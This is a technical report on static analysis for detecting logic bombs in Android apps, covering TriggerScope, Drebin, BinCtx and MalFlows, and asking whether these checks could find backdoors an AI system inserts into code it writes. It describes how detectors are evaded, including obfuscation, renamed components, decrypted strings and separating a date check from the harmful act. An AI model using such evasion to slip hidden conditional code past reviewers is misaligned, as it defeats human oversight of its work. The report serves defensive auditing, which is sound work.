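# Static analysis with trigger context as a check for hidden conditional backdoors in AI-written software

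## What a triggered backdoor is and what an Android package reveals

A triggered backdoor, often called a logic bomb, is harmful code in a program that runs only under a specific, usually narrow condition, such as a date, a place, or a text message containing certain words. Until then the program does what its users expect, so it tends to pass ordinary tests. Much of the research on finding such code concerns Android apps, where malware authors use the technique to get past app stores' checks. The same technique would work in software that an AI system writes or modifies, since its reviewers would also see a program that passes its tests.

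*TriggerScope*, a study of Android logic bombs by Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, describes a navigation app for soldiers. The app reads the phone's GPS position, sends it to a server and displays the route that comes back. Its code also compares the current date with 22 December 2016. The app requests the shortest route up to that date and a long one after it, and displays both in the same way.

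A tester who runs the app before the date will see only shortest routes, however many she requests. Setting the phone's clock forward would expose the other branch, but she would have to think of doing that, choose a late enough date, and notice that the route was longer than necessary. Tools that force a program down both branches reach the long-route code, but as Fratantonio and colleagues point out, they have no specification of what the app should do, so they cannot identify a long route as wrong.

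The app's permissions also look normal. A navigation app needs access to the phone's location and the network. This one makes a network request on both branches and sends GPS data to the server, as a user would expect from the store description. The only odd thing in the program is the date check, which is what the *TriggerScope* method examines. This example is invented, but real spyware uses the same technique. RCSAndroid, which the company HackingTeam sold to governments and police forces, stays dormant until it receives a text message from a specific sender containing a specific command. It came to light after a leak of the company's files in July 2015.

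### Event triggers and guard conditions

Researchers use "trigger" to mean different things. In *Dark Hazard*, Pan, Wang and colleagues use it for a branch condition, the test in an if statement. Fratantonio and colleagues use it only for a suspiciously narrow condition that also controls something sensitive. In *Difuzer*, Samhi, Li and colleagues (2021) use it for the condition together with the code on both of its branches. In *AppContext*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2015) describe events, such as a click or an incoming call, as triggering a behaviour, and treat the conditions between the event and the behaviour separately.

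This report keeps their separation but uses plainer names. An *event trigger* is the system or user event that starts a piece of code, such as an arriving text message or a pressed button. A *guard condition* is a test inside the code that decides whether an operation runs after the code has started. Yang and colleagues illustrate both with MoonSms, a festive-greetings app into which someone had inserted malicious code. The app sends text messages in three situations.

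| Event trigger | Guard condition | What the message is for |
|---|---|---|
| The user presses "Send" | None | The greeting the user chose |
| The phone's signal strength changes | The time is between 11 pm and 5 am | Contact with a malicious server |
| The user opens the app | At least 12 hours have passed since the last recorded connection | Contact with a malicious server |

The three rows differ only in the first two columns. The permission and the call to the phone's messaging function are the same in each, so an analyst who lists permissions and calls will find only that a greetings app sends texts, which is unremarkable.

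Either the event trigger or the guard condition can be suspicious on its own. In the navigation app, the event trigger is innocent because the user has asked for a route, so the suspicion rests on the guard condition. *From Signals to Behaviors* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the reverse example, a fake banking app that copies each incoming text message to a remote server. The app doesn't wait for a particular date or sender. It is suspicious because a banking app is acting on an event the user knows nothing about.

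The line between the two is not always clear. Android lets a programmer schedule a job that the system runs only under certain conditions, such as when the phone is charging or connected to a network. Samhi, Just and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Conditional Implicit Calls to Improve Static and Dynamic Analysis*, stress that such code contains no if statement. The condition is an argument to a scheduling function, and the system tests it. It acts as a guard condition, but a detector that inspects only branches will miss it. Scheduling of this general kind is also too common to count as evidence of malice. The researchers found calls that can set up such jobs in 576 of 3,000 harmless apps and 350 of 3,000 malicious ones.

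A *sensitive operation* is a call that reaches private data, money, files, the network or some other protected resource. When it runs only behind a guard condition it becomes a *hidden sensitive operation*, a term from Pan and colleagues that the *Difuzer* paper makes precise. Take a conditional statement *c* that tests a predicate π. Let *T* be the set of statements that the program can reach only through *c* and that run if and only if π is true, and let *F* be the corresponding set for π false. Code that runs whichever way the test comes out belongs to neither. If *S* is a piece of sensitive behaviour, then *c* hides it when

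*S* ⊆ *T* or *S* ⊆ *F*.

Harm is deliberately not part of the definition. In the navigation app, the definition covers both the request for the shortest route and the request for the long one, because each is entirely within one branch of the date check. For an operation to count as a logic bomb, Samhi and colleagues also require it to look suspicious given the app's purpose, as when a calculator reads the user's location, and to contain malicious code. Malicious code has no formal definition, so deciding whether code is malicious requires human judgment or some approximation of it.

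A hidden sensitive operation does not show that an app is malicious, because most such operations are legitimate. Pan and colleagues scanned 338,354 apps and found hidden sensitive operations in 18.7% of them. Many games, for instance, stop running when they detect an emulator, which simulates a phone on a computer. Malware authors add the same check so that their code does nothing harmful while an analyst is watching.

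### What is in the package

An Android app reaches the phone as a single file, the APK. Its contents are unusually informative, and the detectors depend on that.

The program itself is in files of *bytecode*, compiled instructions for Android's virtual machine. Bytecode keeps the names of the Android functions that the app calls and the types of their arguments, which native machine code largely discards. But conditions are harder to read in bytecode than in source code. In the navigation app's source code, the date check reads roughly "if now is after target". In the bytecode, the program loads the numbers 12, 22 and 2016 into registers, builds a date from them, calls a function named "after", and stores the result. The branch instruction that follows, `if-eqz`, only tests whether a register holds zero, so an analyst has to work backwards from it to discover that the condition involves a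 date.

An Android package contains a *manifest* alongside its bytecode. Android Open Source Project's *App security* describes the manifest as the control file for the app's main parts, or *components*. There are four kinds of component. An activity is a screen, a service does work in the background, a broadcast receiver waits for announcements such as the arrival of a text message, and a content provider shares stored data. The system and other components start a component by sending it a message called an intent. A component's entry in the manifest can include *intent filters*, which list the intents it will respond to. If a receiver's filter lists the arrival of a text message, the manifest shows that this event is the receiver's trigger.

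The manifest also lists the *permissions* the app requests, such as the right to send texts or use the camera. According to Android Developers' *App manifest overview*, the system cannot start a component class that the manifest omits, and the app cannot use a protected feature without the permission for it. Users of Android 6.0 and later can refuse some permissions while the app is running, but the developer must still declare every request in the manifest. An analyst can therefore rule out some behaviour before reading any code, unless the app can bypass Android's security.

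The list is incomplete. Some sensitive operations need no permission, such as writing data to a file, an example Yang and colleagues give. An app can also set up some of its event triggers in code while it runs. Pan and colleagues found operations hidden in a broadcast receiver that an app had created this way, so a manifest that declares no suspicious receivers does not prove that the app has none.

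The text in a package is also useful to an analyst. Android Developers' *Reduce your app size* lists a resource file that holds the words shown to users. The bytecode also contains string constants, including web addresses and fixed phrases that a guard condition might look for in a message. Authors who expect inspection can hide these strings. In one television app that Samhi and colleagues examined, the code decrypts the string "Emulator" before comparing it with the phone's model name, so a search of the package for that word would have found nothing. If the two match, the app shuts down. Otherwise, the malicious code runs.

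Finally, a package may contain *native libraries*, which are compiled to machine code for the phone's processor. Malware often keeps security-relevant logic in them because they are harder to read than bytecode. Song and colleagues' detector takes only the function names from these libraries and uses them as its first clue.

### Following the code without running it

*Static analysis* examines a program without running it. Its main advantage here is that it can inspect the code behind a date check on any day of the year. The Android detectors rely on a few standard techniques.

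A *call graph* maps which functions can call which others, with functions as points and possible calls as arrows. An operation counts as reachable if a chain of arrows leads to it from a place where execution can begin. *Taint analysis* marks a value at its source, such as the function that returns the phone's location, and follows everything computed from it to see whether any reaches a sink, such as a network request. The sink can also be an if statement, in which case the analysis reports that the location, or the clock, influences a guard condition. *Symbolic execution* replaces inputs with symbols and works out what conditions they must meet for each branch to run. In the navigation app, it treats the current time as an unknown, *now*, and finds from the code that the long route requires *now* to be later than 22 December 2016, so the tester doesn't have to guess the date.

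The last two techniques usually depend on the first, and Android makes call graphs hard to build. In a conventional program, an analysis can follow the calls from the main function, but an Android app has no main function. Instead, the system calls into the app at many points, such as when a screen opens or closes, the user presses a button, or a message arrives. The code that makes these calls is in Android itself, so from the app's code alone, a function that answers a button press appears never to be called. This can cause an analysis to miss guard conditions. In MoonSms, the night-time test is in the broadcast receiver, but the call that sends the message is in a separate service, which the receiver starts through the system. Without an arrow between the two in the call graph, an analysis would find the call that sends the text message but miss the test that controls it.

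The usual tool for this work is FlowDroid, an open-source taint analysis that Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues introduced in their 2014 paper *FlowDroid*. Android apps have no main function, so FlowDroid writes an artificial one for each app. This function calls the app's components in every possible order and takes each through its life cycle of starting, pausing, resuming and stopping. It also calls callbacks, the functions that respond to events, but only while the component they belong to is active. To find the callbacks, FlowDroid searches the code reachable so far, adds what it finds to the call graph, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. It also reads the manifest and the screen-layout files, since the link between a button and its function may appear only there.

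FlowDroid found 93% of the data leaks in DroidBench, a set of small test apps written by FlowDroid's own developers, and 86% of its reports were correct. Commercial apps are harder to analyze. In *Where Call Graphs Fall Short*, Islam and Guan (2026) ran five tools on 1,055 commercial apps and compared the resulting call graphs with records of what a subset of the apps did when run with automated input. FlowDroid produced a graph for nearly 95% of the apps. In the median app, however, the graph contained only about 41% of the methods that the app was recorded using from a standard list of sensitive sources and sinks. Across the whole collection, it contained only 6 of the 76 recorded telephony methods, which suggests it could miss backdoors that wait for a text message. Some of the shortfall may come from the comparison itself, which required exact name matches even though the records do not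 always name the version of a method that ran.

Gator, another of the five tools, builds more inclusive graphs. It included about 96% of the listed methods in the median app, but it produced graphs for only 733 of the apps, mostly because it ran out of memory on the others. On the 261 apps used to compare all five tools, its median graph had about 1.67 million arrows, compared with 13,570 for FlowDroid, and nobody knows how many of Gator's arrows correspond to possible calls. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) reports more generally that the algorithms that are most precise about which calls are possible also leave out the most calls that do occur.

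Scheduled jobs are a small example of the problem. On 12 test apps that leak data through such jobs, FlowDroid found two of the leaks. Samhi and colleagues went through the Android framework by hand to list which scheduling functions start which code. With that list, Archer, the tool they built to handle these jobs, found 11.

### Which parts need Android

Much of this method relies on what Android provides. The platform enforces a declared list of permissions and components, its function names have fixed meanings that researchers have catalogued, and an app's store page describes what the app is supposed to do. A web service or a code change from an AI system may come with none of these. However, the auditor of such code will often have the source, where a date check is still recognisable, and programs in every common language have branches, function calls and data flows. Whether the method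 can audit code that an AI system writes or modifies therefore depends on how much of its success comes from analysing guard conditions and how much comes from the manifest and other information Android supplies.

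## Classifiers that combine bytecode, manifest and library use

The most common way to use the contents of an Android package is to turn them into numbers and train a classifier on apps already known to be harmless or malicious. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) became the model for this approach. Its detector collects eight sets of strings in one quick pass over the manifest and bytecode. Four sets come from the manifest and list the hardware the app asks for, its permissions, the names of its components, and the intents those components respond to. The other four come from the code and list calls that need a permission, the permissions those calls use, calls that often occur in malware, and network addresses.

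Each distinct string becomes one dimension of a vector, about 545,000 in the original experiment. An app has a 1 in the dimensions whose strings it contains and a 0 in the rest. A linear support vector machine, a learning method that looks for the flat boundary that best separates two classes, gives every string *s* a weight *w*ₛ. The score of an app *x* is the sum of the weights of its strings:

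*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ, over all strings *s* in *x*.

Drebin flags an app if its score passes a threshold. In a test on 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, it caught 94% of the malware and flagged 1% of the harmless apps.

Drebin's score is a sum, so an analyst can list the strings that raised it most. For DroidKungFu, a malware family that tries to gain full control of the phone, the list included a change in battery status, an event that many samples use to start a malicious service. This kind of classifier has therefore included event triggers from early on, but not guard conditions. Drebin records which calls the code contains, but not what decides whether they run.

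Drebin also needs similar malware in its training data. When Arp and colleagues left a whole family out of training, Drebin had difficulty detecting it, and adding back ten samples raised the average detection rate by more than 25%. A backdoor written for one program has no family, so there would be no similar samples to train on. Daoudi, Allix and colleagues rebuilt the detector in *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN* (2021) and found that between 89% and 94% of its features were component names and network addresses, which a developer can choose freely. When they renamed one screen in a malicious app that Drebin had flagged, Drebin no longer flagged the app.

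### The three views in BinCtx

Liu, Yang and Xiao (2025), in *BINCTX*, combine a list of strings similar to Drebin's with two other descriptions of the app, which they call views. Their detector is meant to catch both malware and behaviour that breaks store rules without needing special permissions, such as disruptive advertising. Xiao had earlier worked on *AppContext*, which described MoonSms. *BINCTX* includes the manifest partly because events can trigger bad behaviour.

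The first view treats the bytecode as a picture. BinCtx reads the file three bytes at a time and uses the three values, each between 0 and 255, as the red, green and blue of one pixel. A bytecode file opens with the letters "dex", a line break and a version number, which gives these first two pixels:

| Bytes in the file | As text | Pixel (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 65 78 | d, e, x | (100, 101, 120), a bluish grey |
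| 0a 30 33 | line break, 0, 3 | (10, 48, 51), nearly black |

The pixels fill the image row by row, with black pixels in any leftover space, and BinCtx resizes the result to 300 by 300. Liu and colleagues chose this representation partly because accurate call graphs are hard to build for Android. They also noticed that images of samples from the same malware family have similar textures. Images of Fusob, a ransomware family, show fine diagonal stripes, while those of Mecor, a family of unwanted apps, show broad vertical bands.

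DenseNet, a pre-trained image-recognition network, then turns the image into a list of numbers. It slides small filters over the image to detect patterns, and each layer receives the outputs of all the layers before it. BinCtx removes the final layer, which would assign the image to a class, and uses the output of the last transition layer as the vector *b*.

Liu and colleagues call the second view context. BinCtx lists the permissions, components and intent-filter actions in the manifest, and searches the code and the app's text resources for web and IP addresses. If the training apps contain *V* distinct items of these kinds, the view is a vector *c* of *V* zeros and ones. An item that never occurred in training has no dimension, so a new server address does not change the vector.

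For the third view, BinCtx counts the paths through which the app can reach third-party libraries for purposes such as advertising, maps and payments. It starts from FlowDroid's call graph and adds missing edges, such as those for messages between components. A search then lists every path that ends at a call to one of the chosen libraries. With *n*ᵢ paths to library *i*, the view is *n* = (*n*₁, …, *n*ₖ). Because the view counts paths rather than calls, one advertising call that five screens can reach counts at least five times. A date check on the way to the call does not change the count.

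The three vectors differ in length and scale, so a separate layer first converts each of them to a common length. For *v* = *b*, *c* or *n*,

*v*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵥ*v* + *B*ᵥ),

where training sets the numbers in *W* and *B*, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. BinCtx then joins the results end to end and passes them through three hidden layers of 3,000 units each:

*h*₀ = Concat(*b*′, *c*′, *n*′)

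*h*ᵢ = ReLU(*W*ᵢ*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ), for *i* = 1, 2, 3.

A final layer turns *h*₃ into a probability for each of seven classes. The classifier uses three views so that if an attacker spoils one, for instance by scrambling the code, the other two should still point to the right class.

### How well BinCtx classifies apps

The seven classes are three malware families, three kinds of undesired behaviour, and harmless apps. The harmless apps come from Google Play and passed VirusTotal's antivirus scanners. The labels for undesired behaviour come from users' comments on an app platform, and Liu and colleagues accept that such labels are subjective. The text of the paper gives 2,992 apps with undesired behaviour and 7,000 harmless ones, but its table of classes gives 4,581 and 8,632, and the paper does not explain the difference.

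The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reports that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases found). DeepRefiner, an earlier detector that examines an app's XML files and then its instructions, was the best of the five competitors. The "bytecode only" column shows scores for a version of BinCtx without the other two views.

| Class | Apps | BinCtx | Bytecode only | DeepRefiner |
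|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8,632 | 97.49 | 94.86 | 93.58 |
| Ad disruption | 4,136 | 91.54 | 85.78 | 74.72 |
| Payment deception | 289 | 89.87 | 59.67 | 67.73 |
| Illegal redirection | 156 | 87.27 | 63.20 | 71.47 |
| FakeInst (malware) | 1,199 | 98.99 | 97.96 | 94.74 |
| Fusob (malware) | 1,199 | 99.50 | 99.50 | 84.73 |
| Mecor (malware) | 1,200 | 98.48 | 98.48 | 89.80 |
| Average | | 94.73 | 85.64 | 82.43 |

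BinCtx's macro average, which gives every class equal weight regardless of size, is 12.3 points higher than DeepRefiner's. The paper's headline figure of 14.92% is the same gap as a percentage of DeepRefiner's score. If a fifth of the apps are held back for testing, about 31 of them are cases of illegal redirection, so classifying one more or one fewer correctly changes that class's recall by about three points.

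The malware scores are high because most samples in a family are variants of one another, as Liu and colleagues point out. A random split puts near-copies in both the training and the test data, and is an easier test than training on older apps and testing on newer ones.

One image-based detector was tested for resistance to obfuscation, which rewrites code to make it harder to analyse, by running 400 open-source apps from the F-Droid catalogue through a commercial tool. The F1 score fell from 90 to 84, a small drop for a detector that relies on the raw bytes. By contrast, *DMLDroid* (2025), another image-based detector, assumes that mapping consecutive bytes to colours is brittle under obfuscation.

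An experiment in *DexRay* (Daoudi, Samhi and colleagues, 2021) suggests why the two can both be right. DexRay is a deliberately simple detector that converts a program's bytes to grey pixels and resizes the result to a single row of 16,384 pixels. Trained on ordinary apps, it had a recall of 0.95 on ordinary apps and 0.13 on obfuscated ones. Drebin's recall on the same obfuscated apps was 0.90, since obfuscation doesn't change features such as requested permissions. But when the researchers added obfuscated copies of a quarter of the training apps, DexRay's recall on obfuscated apps rose to 0.92. BinCtx had this advantage from the start, because more than 87% of its harmless apps and 96% of the others were obfuscated. The F-Droid result probably reflects the training data more than the three views. It is also weak evidence about catching malware, since F-Droid's apps are presumably almost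 all harmless.

The adversarial test used malicious apps that other researchers had altered to mislead detectors, by adding code that never runs and by editing the manifest. BinCtx scored 77.17 and DeepRefiner 59.57, while two detectors that use only bytecode images scored about 44. Liu and colleagues credit the call graph for this result. They argue that the context and library features are built by following the code from its entry points, so dead code does not affect them. By their own description of the method, however, this is true only of the library counts. The context vector comes from the manifest, which the attack edits, and from a search through every instruction, including those that can never run. The researchers who altered the apps were also not targeting BinCtx, and an attacker who did might well do better.

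### How much each view contributes

In the table, removing the context and library views does not lower the scores for Fusob and Mecor, and lowers the score for FakeInst by about one point. The score for payment deception falls from 89.87 to 59.67. An app that deceives users about payments can have bytecode much like that of any other shop or game, and presumably differs in which payment services it uses and how. Without these two views, BinCtx does worse than DeepRefiner on this class and on illegal redirection.

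Because this experiment removes both views together, it cannot show whether the help came from the library counts or from the manifest, which is the important question for hidden triggers. Liu and colleagues used *permutation importance* to separate the two. They shuffled one view at a time among the apps, so that each app kept two of its own vectors and received the third from another app, and measured how far accuracy fell. The drop was 0.58 for the bytecode, 0.24 for the libraries and 0.09 for the context. Taken at face value, these results mean that the manifest hardly matters.

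The general formula, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) give it in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, is

VIⱼ = Σᵢ [*L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ′)) − *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ))].

Here *L* measures the error of a prediction, *y*ᵢ is the correct answer for case *i*, and *x*ᵢ′ is that case with feature *j* replaced by a value from another case. The result measures how much one trained model relies on a feature. It does not measure how much worse detection would be without the feature, and the two can differ widely when features overlap. The views in BinCtx clearly overlap, because an app with an advertising library has that library's code in its bytecode, call paths leading to it, and often an entry for it in the manifest.

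A useful feature can appear unimportant when other features carry the same information. In the scikit-learn software library's worked example, *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a model for diagnosing breast cancer is 97% accurate, yet shuffling any one feature lowers its accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points because each is closely correlated with others. The low score for context in BinCtx could have the same cause.

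It can also have the reverse effect, because shuffling produces cases that do not exist, and a model's output for them is little more than guesswork. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy creates pregnant men. In their simulations, five features had the same influence on the outcome, but two were strongly correlated. With neural networks and random forests, the correlated pair ranked above the other three. In BinCtx, shuffling produces cases such as an app with the bytecode of a card game and the manifest of a banking app.

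The figure of 0.58 for bytecode looks like an effect of this kind. About 51% of the apps are harmless, so always answering "harmless" would give an accuracy of about 0.51. A drop of 0.58 leaves an accuracy of 0.42 at most. No sensible classifier trained without the bytecode would do that badly, so the figure cannot measure how much information the bytecode adds. It mostly shows that BinCtx performs very badly when the bytecode belongs to a different app. The figure for libraries has a similar problem. When Liu and colleagues removed both libraries and context and retrained the classifier, F1 weighted by class size fell by only about 0.036, far less than the drop of 0.24 from shuffling the libraries alone.

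Hooker and Mentch recommend removing a feature and retraining, among other remedies, and *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a statistical test for importance scores that are unreliable for this reason. Liu and colleagues did not retrain BinCtx with only the context features removed, so their work does not establish how useful the manifest is. PRAXIS, a detector built around language models, gives the opposite result on context.

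Other attempts to combine views have had mixed success. *Integrating APK Image and Text Data for Enhanced Threat Detection* (Arifin, 2026) paired bytecode images with text such as permissions, using CLIP, a model that relates images to words, and found limited potential in the combination. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used 858,859 apps and three views: strings from the package, records of what the app did in a test environment, and features of its call graph. When one standard classifier, LightGBM, was trained on apps from 2013, the best combination of views beat the best single view by one point of F1 on apps from 2014 (92.6 against 91.6). The combination was slightly behind on apps from 2016 and 2017. Its largest lead, 12 points, was on apps from 2018 to 2025, when detection was already poor with either approach (47.9 against 35.7).

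### What happens to a guard condition

Two versions of the soldiers' navigation app, one with the date check and one that always requests the shortest route, would have the same manifest and network addresses. They would also reach the same libraries by the same paths, because a call graph records calls but not the conditions on them. Two of BinCtx's three vectors would therefore be identical, and any difference would have to come from the bytecode image.

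The resized image holds 300 × 300 × 3 = 270,000 values, so a seven-megabyte bytecode file has to shrink about 26-fold to fit. If the original image is square, each final pixel represents a block of roughly five by five original pixels, and adjacent rows of that block come from places in the file about 4,600 bytes apart. A date check takes up a few dozen bytes, which resizing either blends with unrelated code or discards, depending on the method. Adding the check also shifts all the code after it, but so would any harmless addition of the same length.

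Liu and colleagues acknowledge that large apps lose information this way, and resolution seems to matter somewhat, since Arifin got better results from larger colour images. But the *DexRay* experiments suggest that these classifiers never depended on fine detail. When Daoudi and colleagues cut their images from 16,384 pixels to 256, the scores fell by no more than 5%, and enlarging them brought no significant gain. A few hundred grey values can preserve a program's general make-up, such as how much of it is code and how much is text, or whether it contains a familiar block of library code, but they cannot preserve an individual if statement.

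Daoudi and colleagues also question what image classifiers learn. They cite a well-known model that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow. They also object to square images of code in general, because vertically adjacent pixels have no relation in the program.

The training data are a more basic obstacle, because none of the seven classes consists of logic bombs. Three depend on users' complaints, and users cannot complain about a backdoor whose trigger date has not arrived. Liu and colleagues use "triggers" to mean the events that an app declares in its manifest. The context vector for MoonSms would have a 1 for the change in signal strength, if some training app responded to the same event, and another 1 for permission to send texts. The vector does not connect the two, and it leaves out the check for whether the time is between 11 pm and 5 am.

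BinCtx is therefore a good detector of apps that resemble known bad apps, but its results are not evidence that it can find triggered backdoors. This limits its use for auditing AI-written code, because a backdoor that an AI system inserted into an ordinary program would have no earlier variants, and the rest of the program would look the same as before. Like other static methods, BinCtx also has trouble with native code and with calls to functions whose names the program computes at run time.

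### Conditions as a view of their own

*MalFlows* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes guard conditions in the classifier's input. Its detector also combines three views, but all three describe relations within the program: which conditions guard which sensitive calls, which data flow from which source to which sink, and which components send which intents.

To build the first view, MalFlows looks for a branch that execution must pass through to reach a sensitive call, but from which it can also go another way. Just before that branch, it inserts a call to a dummy function, with the tested variables as arguments. FlowDroid does not normally accept an if statement as a sink, but it accepts the dummy call, so it can report where the tested values come from. MalFlows then labels each source using a fixed list of categories. For example, a test that depends on the phone's ID number gets the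 label "unique identifier".

MalFlows represents apps, conditions, calls, components and intent actions as points in one large network. Two apps are close together in it if, for instance, conditions with the same label guard the same call in both. MalFlows takes random walks through the network and derives from them a vector of 128 numbers per app for each view, using a technique developed to place words with similar uses near one another. BinCtx joins its vectors end to end, but MalFlows fuses them by *attention*, which means that it computes three weights for each app, multiplies each vector by its weight and adds the results. For one malicious app that every competing detector missed, the weights were 0.41 for conditions, 0.25 for data flows and 0.34 for components.

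On 31,301 apps from 2017 to 2024, MalFlows classified 98.34% correctly, compared with 93.97% for Drebin trained on the same data. Meng and colleagues also tested every pair of views, which Liu and colleagues did not do for BinCtx. The pair without guard conditions reached 94.54% accuracy, the pair without data flows 94.65%, and the pair without components 95.03%. Guard conditions alone reached 94.11%. On these figures, guard conditions contribute at least as much as either of the other two views.

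Extracting the data took 12 rented servers more than three months, or nearly an hour of server time per app. The target is again malware in general, so the result shows that malicious and harmless apps tend to guard different things, but not that MalFlows can pick out a logic bomb. The labels would make that difficult. Among apps from 2018 to 2022, about 77% of the conditions in malware and 87% of those in harmless apps fell into no category. Where a condition does get a label, the label records only the kind of information the condition depends on, not the value it compares that information with, so a check for 22 December 2016 and a check for the last day of a sale would look the same.

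## Extracting the condition that guards an operation

The conditions that Meng and colleagues feed to their classifier no longer contain the value they test for, but TriggerScope, which Fratantonio and colleagues published in 2016, keeps that value. It recovers roughly what the programmer wrote, "now is after 22 December 2016", from the navigation app's bytecode and finds the code that this condition controls.

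A logic bomb stays hidden only if its condition fails during ordinary use and testing, so TriggerScope looks for narrow conditions and gives much less weight to the code they guard. AppContext instead starts from a short list of operations typical of malware and then identifies which inputs control them. Because it accepts any check on those inputs, a longer list would make it flag far too many apps. It would miss the navigation app because the app's network requests look normal.

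### Recovering the meaning of a check

TriggerScope first symbolically executes the whole app, including the messages that components send one another, mainly to record where each value comes from. When the code gets the current time from Android, TriggerScope tags the result `#now`. It tags the current location `#here` and an incoming text message `#sms`. Parts of these values have longer tags, such as `#now/#month`, `#sms/#body` and `#sms/#sender`.

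As the program computes with a tagged value, TriggerScope builds an *expression tree*, a record of the operations and their inputs. For the register that the navigation app's `if-eqz` instruction tests, the tree has the function "after" at the top and two leaves below it, `#now` and the fixed date. Written on one line, it is

(#now after Date(2016/12/22)).

TriggerScope needs a model of each Java and Android function that handles dates, places or text. For a function without a model, it assumes that any tag on an argument passes to the result. If the code writes a tagged value to a file that TriggerScope cannot identify, TriggerScope treats later file reads as tagged. Both assumptions risk false alarms to avoid missing tagged values.

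Fratantonio and colleagues also give each reading of the clock its own number, to tell recurring checks from checks against a fixed date. For example, a game might store the time when a level starts and do something once five seconds have passed. That check depends on the clock, but it compares two readings with each other and succeeds every few seconds.

### Working out what the check controls

TriggerScope divides each function into *basic blocks*, runs of instructions without a branch in the middle. It then labels each branch with a *block predicate*, the condition for going from one block to the next. In the navigation app, the branch to the long route gets the predicate *p*:

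(!= (#now after Date(2016/12/22)) 0).

The branch to the shortest route gets ¬*p*, meaning "not *p*".

Each block predicate covers a single step, so TriggerScope combines them into a *path predicate*, which covers every way of reaching a block from the start of the function. To do this, it walks backwards from the block, joining successive conditions with "and" (∧) and alternative paths with "or" (∨). Let *q* be the condition that must hold for execution to reach the date check.

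| Block | Path predicate as first computed | After simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Check the date | *q* | *q* |
| Request the long route | *p* ∧ *q* | *p* ∧ *q* |
| Request the shortest route | ¬*p* ∧ *q* | ¬*p* ∧ *q* |
| Display the route | (*p* ∧ *q*) ∨ (¬*p* ∧ *q*) | *q* |

The last row shows why the simplification is necessary. The app displays a route whatever the date, but the first version of the formula mentions *p*, so the display code seems to depend on the date. The distributive law removes the false dependency:

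(*p* ∧ *q*) ∨ (¬*p* ∧ *q*) = (*p* ∨ ¬*p*) ∧ *q* = *q*.

Without this simplification, all the code after a date check, up to the end of the function, would appear to depend on the check. Simplifying such formulas is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but Fratantonio and colleagues found it fast enough on the apps they analyzed.

Very little of this depends on Android. An auditor could compute path predicates for AI-written code in the same way, given a list of the functions that supply its inputs.

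### When a condition counts as a trigger

TriggerScope then applies a rule for each kind of input. A time condition is suspicious if it consists of one or more checks that the current time is before or after a constant. A location condition is suspicious if it tests whether the phone's coordinates are within certain bounds, and a text-message condition is suspicious if it checks the body or sender for a hard-coded pattern.

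These rules detect a fixed value that the developer chose in advance, which is only a rough sign that a condition is narrow. The navigation app's condition, for example, holds on every day after 22 December 2016, so it is narrow only to someone who tests the app before then.

TriggerScope treats a suspicious condition as a trigger if the blocks behind it, or any functions they call, contain a sensitive operation. The list of sensitive operations includes file operations and every Android function that needs a permission, and Fratantonio and colleagues admit that most of its entries have no bearing on security. In the navigation app, the network request on either branch is enough to make the condition a trigger.

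An attacker could also separate the test from the act. The date check might only set a variable called "expired", and another function might later read that variable and send the data. TriggerScope handles this by noting every variable and object that a guarded block changes, finding the conditions that depend on them, and repeating the search from there. The formal definition covers both cases. A predicate *p* is a trigger if

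isSuspicious(*p*) ∧ ∃*F*: (isSensitive(*F*) ∧ controlsExec(*p*, *F*)),

where *F* is a set of basic blocks. The last term, controlsExec(*p*, *F*), is true if *p* is part of the path predicate for *F*. It is also true if *p* directly controls some other code *F*′, *F*′ changes a variable or object that a second predicate *p*′ depends on, and controlsExec(*p*′, *F*) is true.

Finally, a few post-filters discard checks that fit the definition but are plainly harmless. For example, programmers often compare a stored time with 0 or −1 to see whether it has been set.

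### The original results

Fratantonio and colleagues took their harmless apps from Google Play, choosing only those that use time or location functions or can receive text messages. TriggerScope finished more than 80% of each group within its limit of one hour per app, which left 9,313 harmless apps. Of the 14 malicious apps, 11 were written by a government contractor to imitate state-sponsored malware, for a project of the US military research agency DARPA. The other three were real malware: RCSAndroid, a member of the Zitmo family of banking malware, and Holy Colbert, which sent spam to everyone in the phone's contact list if the date was 21 May 2011.

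The next table shows how many harmless apps TriggerScope flagged as the researchers switched on one step after another.

| Steps in use | Harmless apps flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Find any check on time, location or text messages | 1,386 | 14.88% |
| Keep only suspicious checks | 462 | 4.96% |
| Keep only those that control a sensitive operation | 117 | 1.26% |
| Apply the post-filters | 35 | 0.38% |

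All 14 malicious apps remained flagged at every step. That result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had selected the 14 as relevant to their analysis, and all of them used the three kinds of input that TriggerScope models. The sample is also so small that, even if it had been random, a detector that misses 19% of logic bombs would catch all 14 about one time in twenty. The researchers also looked for misses among the harmless apps and found none after reading the 82 that the post-filters had discarded and spending about ten minutes on each of 20 others.

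They also read the 35 flagged apps and found that each contained a check of the kind TriggerScope had reported. Several apps tested whether a trial period had expired. One welcomed users to Yamagata Station in Japan when they came near it, and a banking app looked for text messages from its bank's own number.

Two of the apps had something close to a real backdoor. RemoteLock lets people lock and unlock a phone by texting it a keyword of their choice. TriggerScope found that the app also compares each message with a fixed string of more than fifty jumbled letters, and when the researchers sent that string to a locked phone, it unlocked. MyRemotePhone, which helps users find a lost phone, sends the phone's GPS position to anyone whose message contains "MPS:" and "gps". Another of the 35 apps offers the same service but answers only trusted numbers. Because the researchers had labelled everything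 from Google Play harmless, they counted RemoteLock and MyRemotePhone as false positives.

They gave the same task to FlowDroid and two other detectors. Kirin applies fixed rules to the permissions an app requests. DroidAPIMiner compares the Android functions an app calls with those in known apps.

| Detector | Harmless apps flagged | Malicious apps missed |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin | 594 of 9,309 | 8 of 14 |
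| DroidAPIMiner | 0 of 9,313 | 11 of 14 |
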